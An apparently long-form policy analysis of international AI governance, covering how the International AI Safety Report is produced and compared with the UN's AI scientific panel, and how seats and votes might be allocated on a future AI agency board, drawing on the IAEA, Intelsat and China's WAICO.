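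The nomination rule has its own limits. It gave places to the countries the UK had invited to its summit and to the UN, the EU and the OECD. Only three of Africa's 54 countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) had a nominee, and Ukraine was the only one from the UN's Eastern European group. Governments also interpreted the job differently. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice shows that India chose the AI researcher Balaraman Ravindran, while Türkiye chose its industry ministry's director for EU and foreign relations. Australia and the Philippines had no nominee at that point. A poorly qualified nominee does less damage here than on a panel that selects authors, because the report loses only useful comments.

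### Five publications in 21 months

The first rules appeared on 1 February 2024 and the interim report that May, a much faster pace than any IPCC assessment. The 2025 edition also shows how late the chair can intervene. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and shortly afterwards OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a signed note, with a chart, before publication in January. Review by a plenary of governments could have taken a week. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had thought was out of reach. He also warned that there was no public information yet about how the model performed on real work.

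Even yearly editions proved too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they were adding shorter updates. The first, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report 2025*, appeared in October and covered new capabilities. The second, by Bengio and colleagues, followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

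Producing the report quickly means relying on some sources that have not been peer reviewed. The 2024 rules allow such sources as long as they are of high quality. The writers must judge that quality themselves, and much of the newest evidence comes from the companies that build the models.

### How the text treats a dispute over pace

Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, and most of the other disputes in the report depend on this one. Governments have years to study job losses or loss of control if progress stalls, but may have only months if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

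The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement by describing several futures and giving a reason for each. The 2026 edition's summary says that progress up to 2030 could slow down because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent rate, or "accelerate dramatically" because AI helps to develop its successors. It does not say who holds each position or how many contributors do. Bengio, who has warned for years about the most dangerous possibilities, had control over the wording but did not present his own expectation as the finding.

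This is fair to all sides, but a forecast that covers both stagnation and explosive growth can hardly be wrong and gives a minister little help in setting a budget. The 2026 edition tried to be more specific, using scenarios from the OECD and work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions. It projects, for example, that if progress continued at the pace of early 2026, AI systems would complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days by 2030.

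Readers can check this projection because the report goes beyond listing possibilities. Getting from half an hour to two eight-hour working days takes five doublings. At seven months per doubling, the slow end of the range the UN panel gave in July, AI agents would reach two days in early 2029. At METR's November estimate of 3.6 months, they would do so in August 2027. The measures differ in how often the system must succeed, so these dates are approximate, but the projection already looks cautious.

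### Which governments backed it

No government votes on the report, so it is not obvious what "backing" means, and the publicity has used the term inconsistently. In October 2025, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) described the report as backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The following February, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) described it as backed by an advisory panel with nominees from those countries and organisations. The second description is more accurate. Both editions of the report carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

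Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts for the 2025 edition. For the 2026 edition, 29 did, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), and the missing country was the United States. The United States still had a nominee in July 2025, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. By Bengio's account, the US government commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It gave no public reason.

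About ten days later, the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members, while China stayed with both the panel and the Safety Report. The United States objected to the UN's role in that case, but the UN does not run the Safety Report, and most of the report's writers come from the United States and its allies. The two US refusals are therefore hard to explain by representation. A general retreat from international agreements fits both cases better.

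US-based scientists remained involved after the US government stopped taking part, as they did at the IPCC. Eleven writers and eleven senior advisers of the 2026 edition work at American institutions. The number of US-based writers fell by five while the number of UK-based writers more than doubled, but the lists do not show why.

### Too technical and too narrow

Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of whole systems, criticised the 2025 edition in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). He thinks it identifies real difficulties, such as establishing what a model can do, but then concentrates on technical remedies. He also stresses that reliability and safety are different. A hospital could install a model that reads 99 in 100 scans correctly and still harm patients if nurses have no time to question it or nobody knows who must act on its warnings, and better training of the model would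 not fix those problems.

The 2025 edition's chapter on risk management was titled "Technical approaches to risk management", although it also discussed societal obstacles. The 2026 edition dropped "technical" from the title and added a section on making society more resilient. It also lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers. This suggests that Bengio's team took this kind of criticism seriously, though it doesn't prove that Dobbe's article caused the changes.

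In other respects the scope became narrower. The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright and the "global AI R&D divide" (the gap between countries that develop AI and those that do not). The 2026 edition has none of these and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues say they made the change after extensive consultation, because the uncertainty in this area makes careful analysis especially useful and because other assessments, including the UN panel's, would cover the broader concerns.

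The change matters most to developing countries, which had asked at the UN for more attention to capacity and inclusion. India's minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, supported the report in a foreword, but with a different emphasis. He wrote that for India and the global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and he called for fair access to computing power and data. He also listed concentration of power among the subjects the edition reviews, although it no longer has a section on that.

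Dividing subjects between the two reports is sensible in principle, since the 2025 edition ran to nearly 300 pages and two bodies covering everything would have duplicated each other's work. But the timing was awkward, because the 2026 edition came out on 3 February, a day before Guterres proposed the UN panel's members, and for five months nobody was covering the subjects it had dropped. The decision also belonged to the chair, and under the 2024 rules the fifteen nominees from developing countries could advise him on scope but could not block his decision.

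### Compared with the UN panel's report

| | Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 3 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Length before references | About 150 pages | 46 pages |
| Space for jobs and the economy | Five pages, on jobs alone | Under two pages in the main section |
| Sections on gaps between countries | None | Two |
| Main occasion for use | Summit in India | UN dialogue open to 193 states |

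The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report work at a similar speed. The UN panel published its first report four months after its first meeting, and Bengio's team published its interim report between three and four months after the UK issued the rules. The UN panel has also begun to issue short briefs, as the Safety Report does, and its first dealt with an incident from the same summer. The UN panel is much more evenly balanced by region, so geographical balance does not seem to slow an assessment much. Unlike the IPCC, neither body needs governments to approve its reports line by line.

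The Safety Report covers fewer subjects than the UN panel, but in more depth. Its sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control take up 22 pages, while the UN panel covers security, the environment and other systemic effects in about three. The Safety Report is therefore more useful to officials writing testing rules for frontier models, though those who want to know what AI means for schools or farming have to turn to the UN panel.

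The UN report also contains more evidence about the South. The Safety Report's 2026 edition warns in its main findings that AI adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The UN panel examines what people can do with AI once they have it, with examples such as the faulty translations into Tigrinya. It adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Members from the South may have pushed for this material, but the panel's mandate also required it to cover opportunities and impacts that the Safety Report deliberately left out.

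Governments' use of the two reports is harder to compare. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the UN panel's report informed a meeting of all 193 UN members in Geneva. The Safety Report has gone to successive AI summits, whose hosts choose whom to invite. But its nominees are also tasked with promoting the findings at home, while the UN panel's members have no such duty to a government. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Seoighe said he had acted as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts. Australia's Department of Industry names its nominee and four Australian reviewers on its page about the report. This evidence does not show that either report changed a minister's decision.

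A more basic limit on the comparison is that many of the same people produced both reports. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's. Four more of the UN panel's 40 members had worked on the Safety Report: Heidari as a writer, Ravindran as India's nominee, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers. Mila reports that several people from its community also helped with the UN report. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's nominee to the Safety Report in 2025, heads the office that coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Both reports use the term "evidence dilemma".

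The UN panel could therefore build on two years of work by Bengio's earlier team. Without that work, a panel might have needed much longer than four months. Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence that a finding is correct than agreement between reports by two separate groups would be.

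## Seats and votes in AI bodies that would take decisions

The UN panel and the team behind the International AI Safety Report can warn governments about a dangerous model, but neither they nor any other worldwide body can stop a company from releasing it. Governments have so far created a large forum that holds no votes, a small network of testing institutes, and a Chinese-led organisation that is still collecting ratifications. The two leading AI powers have also held talks.

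| | Who is inside | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | No binding decisions; the co-chairs write a summary |
| Network of government AI institutes | Ten founding members | Joint work by agreement |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Both must agree |

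### Four arrangements in late 2026

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings describes it as the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, along with more than 1,000 other organisations. Companies, universities and campaign groups can register, but nobody can attend purely as an individual, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*.

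Governments weakened the Dialogue's planned output as they negotiated its rules. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, one draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, and the next provided for a negotiated declaration. The final text only calls for the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting to consult governments on "common understandings". The 2026 co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, which Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes as an effort to move attention away from the usual Western countries. Those countries lost little by this choice, since the Dialogue cannot bind them.

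The network of AI safety and security institutes is much smaller. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in November 2024. China was not a founding member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no treaty and gives no member a vote over another's policies. Its members compare methods and test models together. One exercise covered ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu, so a small group can study problems that matter well beyond its members.

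China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. By 9 November 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's first 37 members. By UN regional group, 15 are from Asia-Pacific, 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and four from Eastern Europe. None is from the Western European and Others group, whose members had all joined at least one earlier AI initiative. Kenya is the only country that helped found both WAICO and the institute network.

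According to Magliveras's (2026) article-by-article review of WAICO's agreement, any state can apply to join, and a Council of all members approves applications. The Council must try to reach consensus, but if it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. China, with 1.4 billion people, therefore has the same vote as Dominica, with about 70,000. If all 38 members joined and voted, a decision would need 26 votes, and 13 opponents could block it. The quorum is also two-thirds, so at a meeting of only 26 members, 18 votes would be enough, which is less than half the membership.

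The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with three members, two could hold a meeting and one could carry a decision. That could happen only if the other abstained, because a two-thirds majority would require both votes if both members voted. His broader worry is still reasonable, because a very small group could write the rules of procedure and the budget before most signatories had ratified.

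WAICO's listed functions include training, matching suppliers of AI with customers, and aligning members' rules and technical standards, but not inspecting data centres. It covers only civilian AI. Members will pay according to the Universal Postal Union's classes, and the Council may also take into account their level of development and ability to pay. Richer members will therefore pay more without getting more votes. WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if it approves each contribution and the money does not distort its aims.

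The US–China talks include the fewest countries, but those two develop most of the leading models. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents met again in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that neither government's written statement included this. Each country has a veto because there are only two parties, and the other 191 UN members have no say.

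### The atomic agency's board

People who want a stronger body often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something similar one day. The UN's advisory body considered an AI agency in 2024 but did not recommend creating one yet.

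The IAEA's members, about 180 countries, meet once a year in a General Conference. A 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the decisions in between. Each year the outgoing board fills 13 of the seats. Under the IAEA's statute, it must choose the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no country among those ten, the board must also choose the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference elects the other 22 board members by region for two-year terms.

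Each governor has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, and the budget needs two-thirds. The countries with the most technology therefore have no veto, although they get near-permanent seats. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, even though China and Russia voted against.

The two countries could lose the vote without serious consequences, because the board's main sanction is to report a country to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto. An AI agency on this model would have the same limit unless its founders gave it penalties of its own, such as cutting off a violator's access to advanced chips.

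Deciding which country is "most advanced" is also partly a political judgement. In 1977 the board gave Africa's technology seat to Egypt, although South Africa had the more developed nuclear industry, because other governments objected to apartheid. An AI ranking would be easier to dispute. Counting notable models would help South Korea, while counting researchers per head would help Switzerland and Singapore. Ranking countries by their control of the chip supply would favour the Netherlands, which makes essential chipmaking machinery, and Taiwan, which is not a UN member and would probably be unable to take a seat.

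Rules like these are hard to change once countries hold the seats. The IAEA's members approved an expansion to 43 seats in 1999, but about 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

### Votes by investment

Most proposals for an AI agency name an existing organisation as a model without specifying how seats and votes would be allocated. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford research group Forethought, goes into more detail. It considers a possible multinational project to build AI that matches people at most tasks, and recommends studying Intelsat, which governments created in 1964 to own and run a world satellite network.

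Intelsat allocated votes by investment. The American member, the company Comsat, began with about 61% of them. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members, so Comsat could block anything but could not settle major questions alone. Later rules capped any one member at 40%. Forethought argues that the United States and its allies both did better than they would have if the United States had built the system alone. A country with a long lead will be more willing to share control if it keeps a large part, and its partners may prefer a minority share to none.

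The main objection comes from the same history. The Soviet Union did not join an organisation in which Americans held most of the votes, and in 1971 it and its allies founded a rival, Intersputnik. China would have similar reasons to stay out of an AI project whose votes were weighted towards the United States, and it already has an organisation of its own. Weighted voting is also unpopular with developing countries, which campaigned against it in the 1960s and 1970s (Forethought, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*).

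WAICO's agreement instead gives each country one vote. This appeals to governments that build no leading models, and it poses little risk to China because the organisation cannot force China to do anything. If WAICO gained the power to restrict its members' AI companies, countries that have no such companies could restrict China's by a two-thirds vote.

### One board, three groupings

Suppose governments create an AI agency whose board can order a pause in training a dangerous model. The board has 24 seats, all members vote, and every decision needs at least two-thirds, or 16 votes. The founders are choosing between three ways of dividing the members.

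- **Developed and developing halves.** Each side has twelve seats, and a decision also needs a majority of each side, which is seven votes. The United States sits in one half and China in the other.
- **A leading pair.** The United States and China form one group and the other 22 members form another. A decision also needs a majority of each group.
- **Technology seats and regional seats.** Nine seats go to the countries most advanced in AI and 15 to countries elected by region, roughly the IAEA's proportions. Two-thirds of the whole board is enough.

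| Members voting against | Halves | Leading pair | Technology and regional seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| China alone | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| United States and China | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| United States and five other developed countries | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Eight developing countries, not including China | Fails | Passes | Passes |
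| Any nine members | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Requiring a majority within the leading pair gives the United States and China each an implicit veto. Both must agree to form a majority, so a proposal with 23 votes in favour fails if either country is the only opponent. The ozone fund's double majority gives no single member a veto because each of its groups has seven members.

Small changes in wording matter a great deal in a group this small. If the rule asked for "at least half" of each group instead of a majority, either power's vote would be enough, so neither could block a decision alone. If it counted only members who voted, China could abstain and let an American vote carry the pair. Adding South Korea would also remove the single-country veto, because a majority of three is two. But South Korea is an American ally, so China would have good reason to expect to be outvoted and would probably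 refuse to join.

If the body is divided into developed-country and developing-country halves, neither the United States nor China can block a decision alone, but each needs only five allies from its own half to do so. The United States could seek them among countries such as Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. WAICO may help China find its allies. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts interviewed for CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), suggests that it may give China a standing constituency for its positions at the UN.

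With technology and regional seats, a country needs eight allies to block a decision. The nine technology members could block one together, but if China and the United States disagree, neither can rely on the whole group. Blocking is also harder for poorer countries, which need nine votes instead of the eight that are enough on a board divided into halves.

Both powers would prefer the leading-pair design, which is also the least able to restrain them. A compromise would be to let each veto new obligations but not findings that someone has broken an existing one. Bernard Baruch proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, in an American plan that would have removed the Security Council veto over punishments for violators. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs while the system was being set up.

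### China's place

The ozone treaty and the climate convention group China with the developing countries. At the UN, China usually speaks through the "Group of 77 and China", a bloc whose name sets China slightly apart from the other members. When the General Assembly created the UN's AI panel and the Dialogue, Iraq spoke for this bloc and called for the "full inclusion of developing countries" in AI governance (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

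The arrangement could reasonably continue, because China's average income is still far below that of the United States or Germany and many developing countries regard it as a partner. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 of WAICO's original members as countries of the global South. They include Russia, which the climate convention lists as industrialised, so the label seems to describe political alignment as much as wealth.

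One argument against giving China a seat in the developing half of the board is that its interests would differ from those of countries such as Senegal and Laos. If the board decides which AI models are too dangerous to train, China is one of the two countries with the most to lose from a strict rule. The seat would let it organise opposition among developing countries that might benefit from the rule. India was in a similar position when it fought restrictions on endosulfan.

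Moving China to the developed half would not solve the problem either. China would need five allies in that half, where most countries are friendly to the United States, so it would lose most of its practical power to block decisions. China would therefore be unlikely to accept the change, and an agency without China could not control much of frontier AI.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) distinguishes between AI superpowers, middle powers and developing countries. This grouping fits AI better than a North-South division, but if decisions needed a majority in each group, the superpower group would again have only two members, and either could veto a decision.

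It may be better to define seats by role. The International Civil Aviation Organization elects its council in three parts: states of chief importance in air transport, states that contribute most to navigation facilities, and states chosen so that every region is represented. An AI board could likewise reserve seats for countries that train the largest models, countries that supply chips and computing power, and each region. China would qualify as a developer without giving up its status as a developing country elsewhere. However, the categories should decide only who gets a seat, because requiring a separate majority among the developers would bring the vetoes back.

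### Who gives and who receives

Dividing members into two halves suited the ozone fund, where one side offered money and the other offered cuts in its use of chemicals. In AI, the givers and receivers change with the subject. A limit on the size of training runs would restrict mainly American and Chinese companies, while Uganda would have nothing to cut and no obvious claim to compensation. An agreement to share computing power would put the United States among the givers. China would be on both sides, because it provides models that anyone can download but has trouble getting the best American-designed chips. The United Arab Emirates counts as a developing country under the climate convention but can finance data centres abroad. Germany is rich but depends heavily on foreign models.

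China is already a donor in some respects. Chatham House reports that it has outlined plans for about 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, and its companies' open models are cheap to use. But Chinese agencies have discussed whether to let foreigners keep downloading the most valuable models. A bank in Jakarta that had built its services on those models would care much more about that decision than about the number of training places. Recipients may therefore want votes on conditions of access, and a board concerned only with safety would not give them those votes.

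Blablová doubts that WAICO's written rules will be its main source of influence, since standards may spread along with Chinese models and infrastructure. In the same collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, expects WAICO's training and official networks to make state control of information seem normal. If they are right, equal votes on the Council would do little to offset China's influence as the main supplier of models and infrastructure.

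### A club, a universal body or both

A small club is the quickest way to act. The countries that can test advanced models share confidential results only with governments they trust, and ten countries can agree on a testing method sooner than 193. Forethought observes that small and security-related organisations often require unanimity, which slows decisions but encourages compliance. Members can admit other countries gradually, as they meet the club's standards.

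A club's main weakness is that outsiders have no duty to follow its rules. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Chatham House said ranked third on one index of model performance. Users anywhere can download and change it. If a club without China had required its members to test such models before release, the rule would not have applied to Kimi K3. A club of only the United States and China would close that gap, but everyone else would have to live with an agreement they had not seen.

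Trade restrictions could give outsiders a reason to comply. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify whether countries regulate AI adequately. Members would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries the specialised inputs that AI needs. The ozone treaty restricted trade in a similar way. Such restrictions work best against countries that need the members' markets or chips, but China is developing its own chips and has customers elsewhere. *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026) contrasts China's strategy of open models, low prices and partnerships in the Global South with an American strategy of controlling key technologies and working with allies.

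Universal membership is arguably fairer, because a country with no AI industry can still be harmed by a cyberattack or a failed medical system. It also leaves companies fewer places to move a data centre to avoid the rules.

But a universal body has to choose between two bad voting rules. If it requires consensus, one government can block a decision, as Russia and a few others showed at the first meeting of the new chemicals panel. If it decides by majority vote, countries with no advanced AI companies can pass rules that the United States and China then ignore. The United States voted against appointing the UN's AI panel, which has no power over anyone, so it seems unlikely to accept orders from a majority of the General Assembly.

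A mixed body would have an assembly of all countries and a smaller board. The assembly would agree on general principles, approve the budget and elect most of the board's members. The board would include the leading AI states and make urgent decisions by a two-thirds vote. This would give small countries a say in who decides and the leading states a reason to attend. Of the designs considered here, it is the most likely to combine wide consent with timely decisions.

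Its greatest difficulty is inspection. The IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five countries that the non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose to offer, and when they limited their own arsenals, they did so through separate agreements with each other. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading AI countries, because they are likely to have the most dangerous models. The United States and China might admit each other's inspectors to their data centres before they admitted a team that answered to 24 governments. In that case the agency could monitor everyone else, but the other 22 members of its board would have no vote on the most important limits.
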